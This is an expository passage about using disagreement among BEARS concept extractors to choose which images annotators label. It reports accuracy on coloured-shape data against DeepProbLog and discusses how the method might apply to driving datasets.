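The uncertainty can also reduce the number of concept labels needed, because annotators can label the concepts on which the extractors disagree most instead of labelling images at random. Marconato and colleagues tested this on the patterns of coloured shapes, starting with ten labelled red squares. With BEARS, concept accuracy exceeded 90% after 50 further labels. It levelled off at about 75% when objects were chosen at random or by DeepProbLog's own confidence. DeepProbLog's confidence didn't improve the selection because it was high even where the model was wrong.

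Nobody has published the same test on driving scenes. SDD-OIA would suit it well, since every requested concept label could be read from its data files immediately and without errors. On BDD-OIA, extractors may also disagree because a pedestrian is barely visible or because the action label contradicts the rules. The method would then select the most confusing frames for labelling, and annotators are least reliable on those frames.
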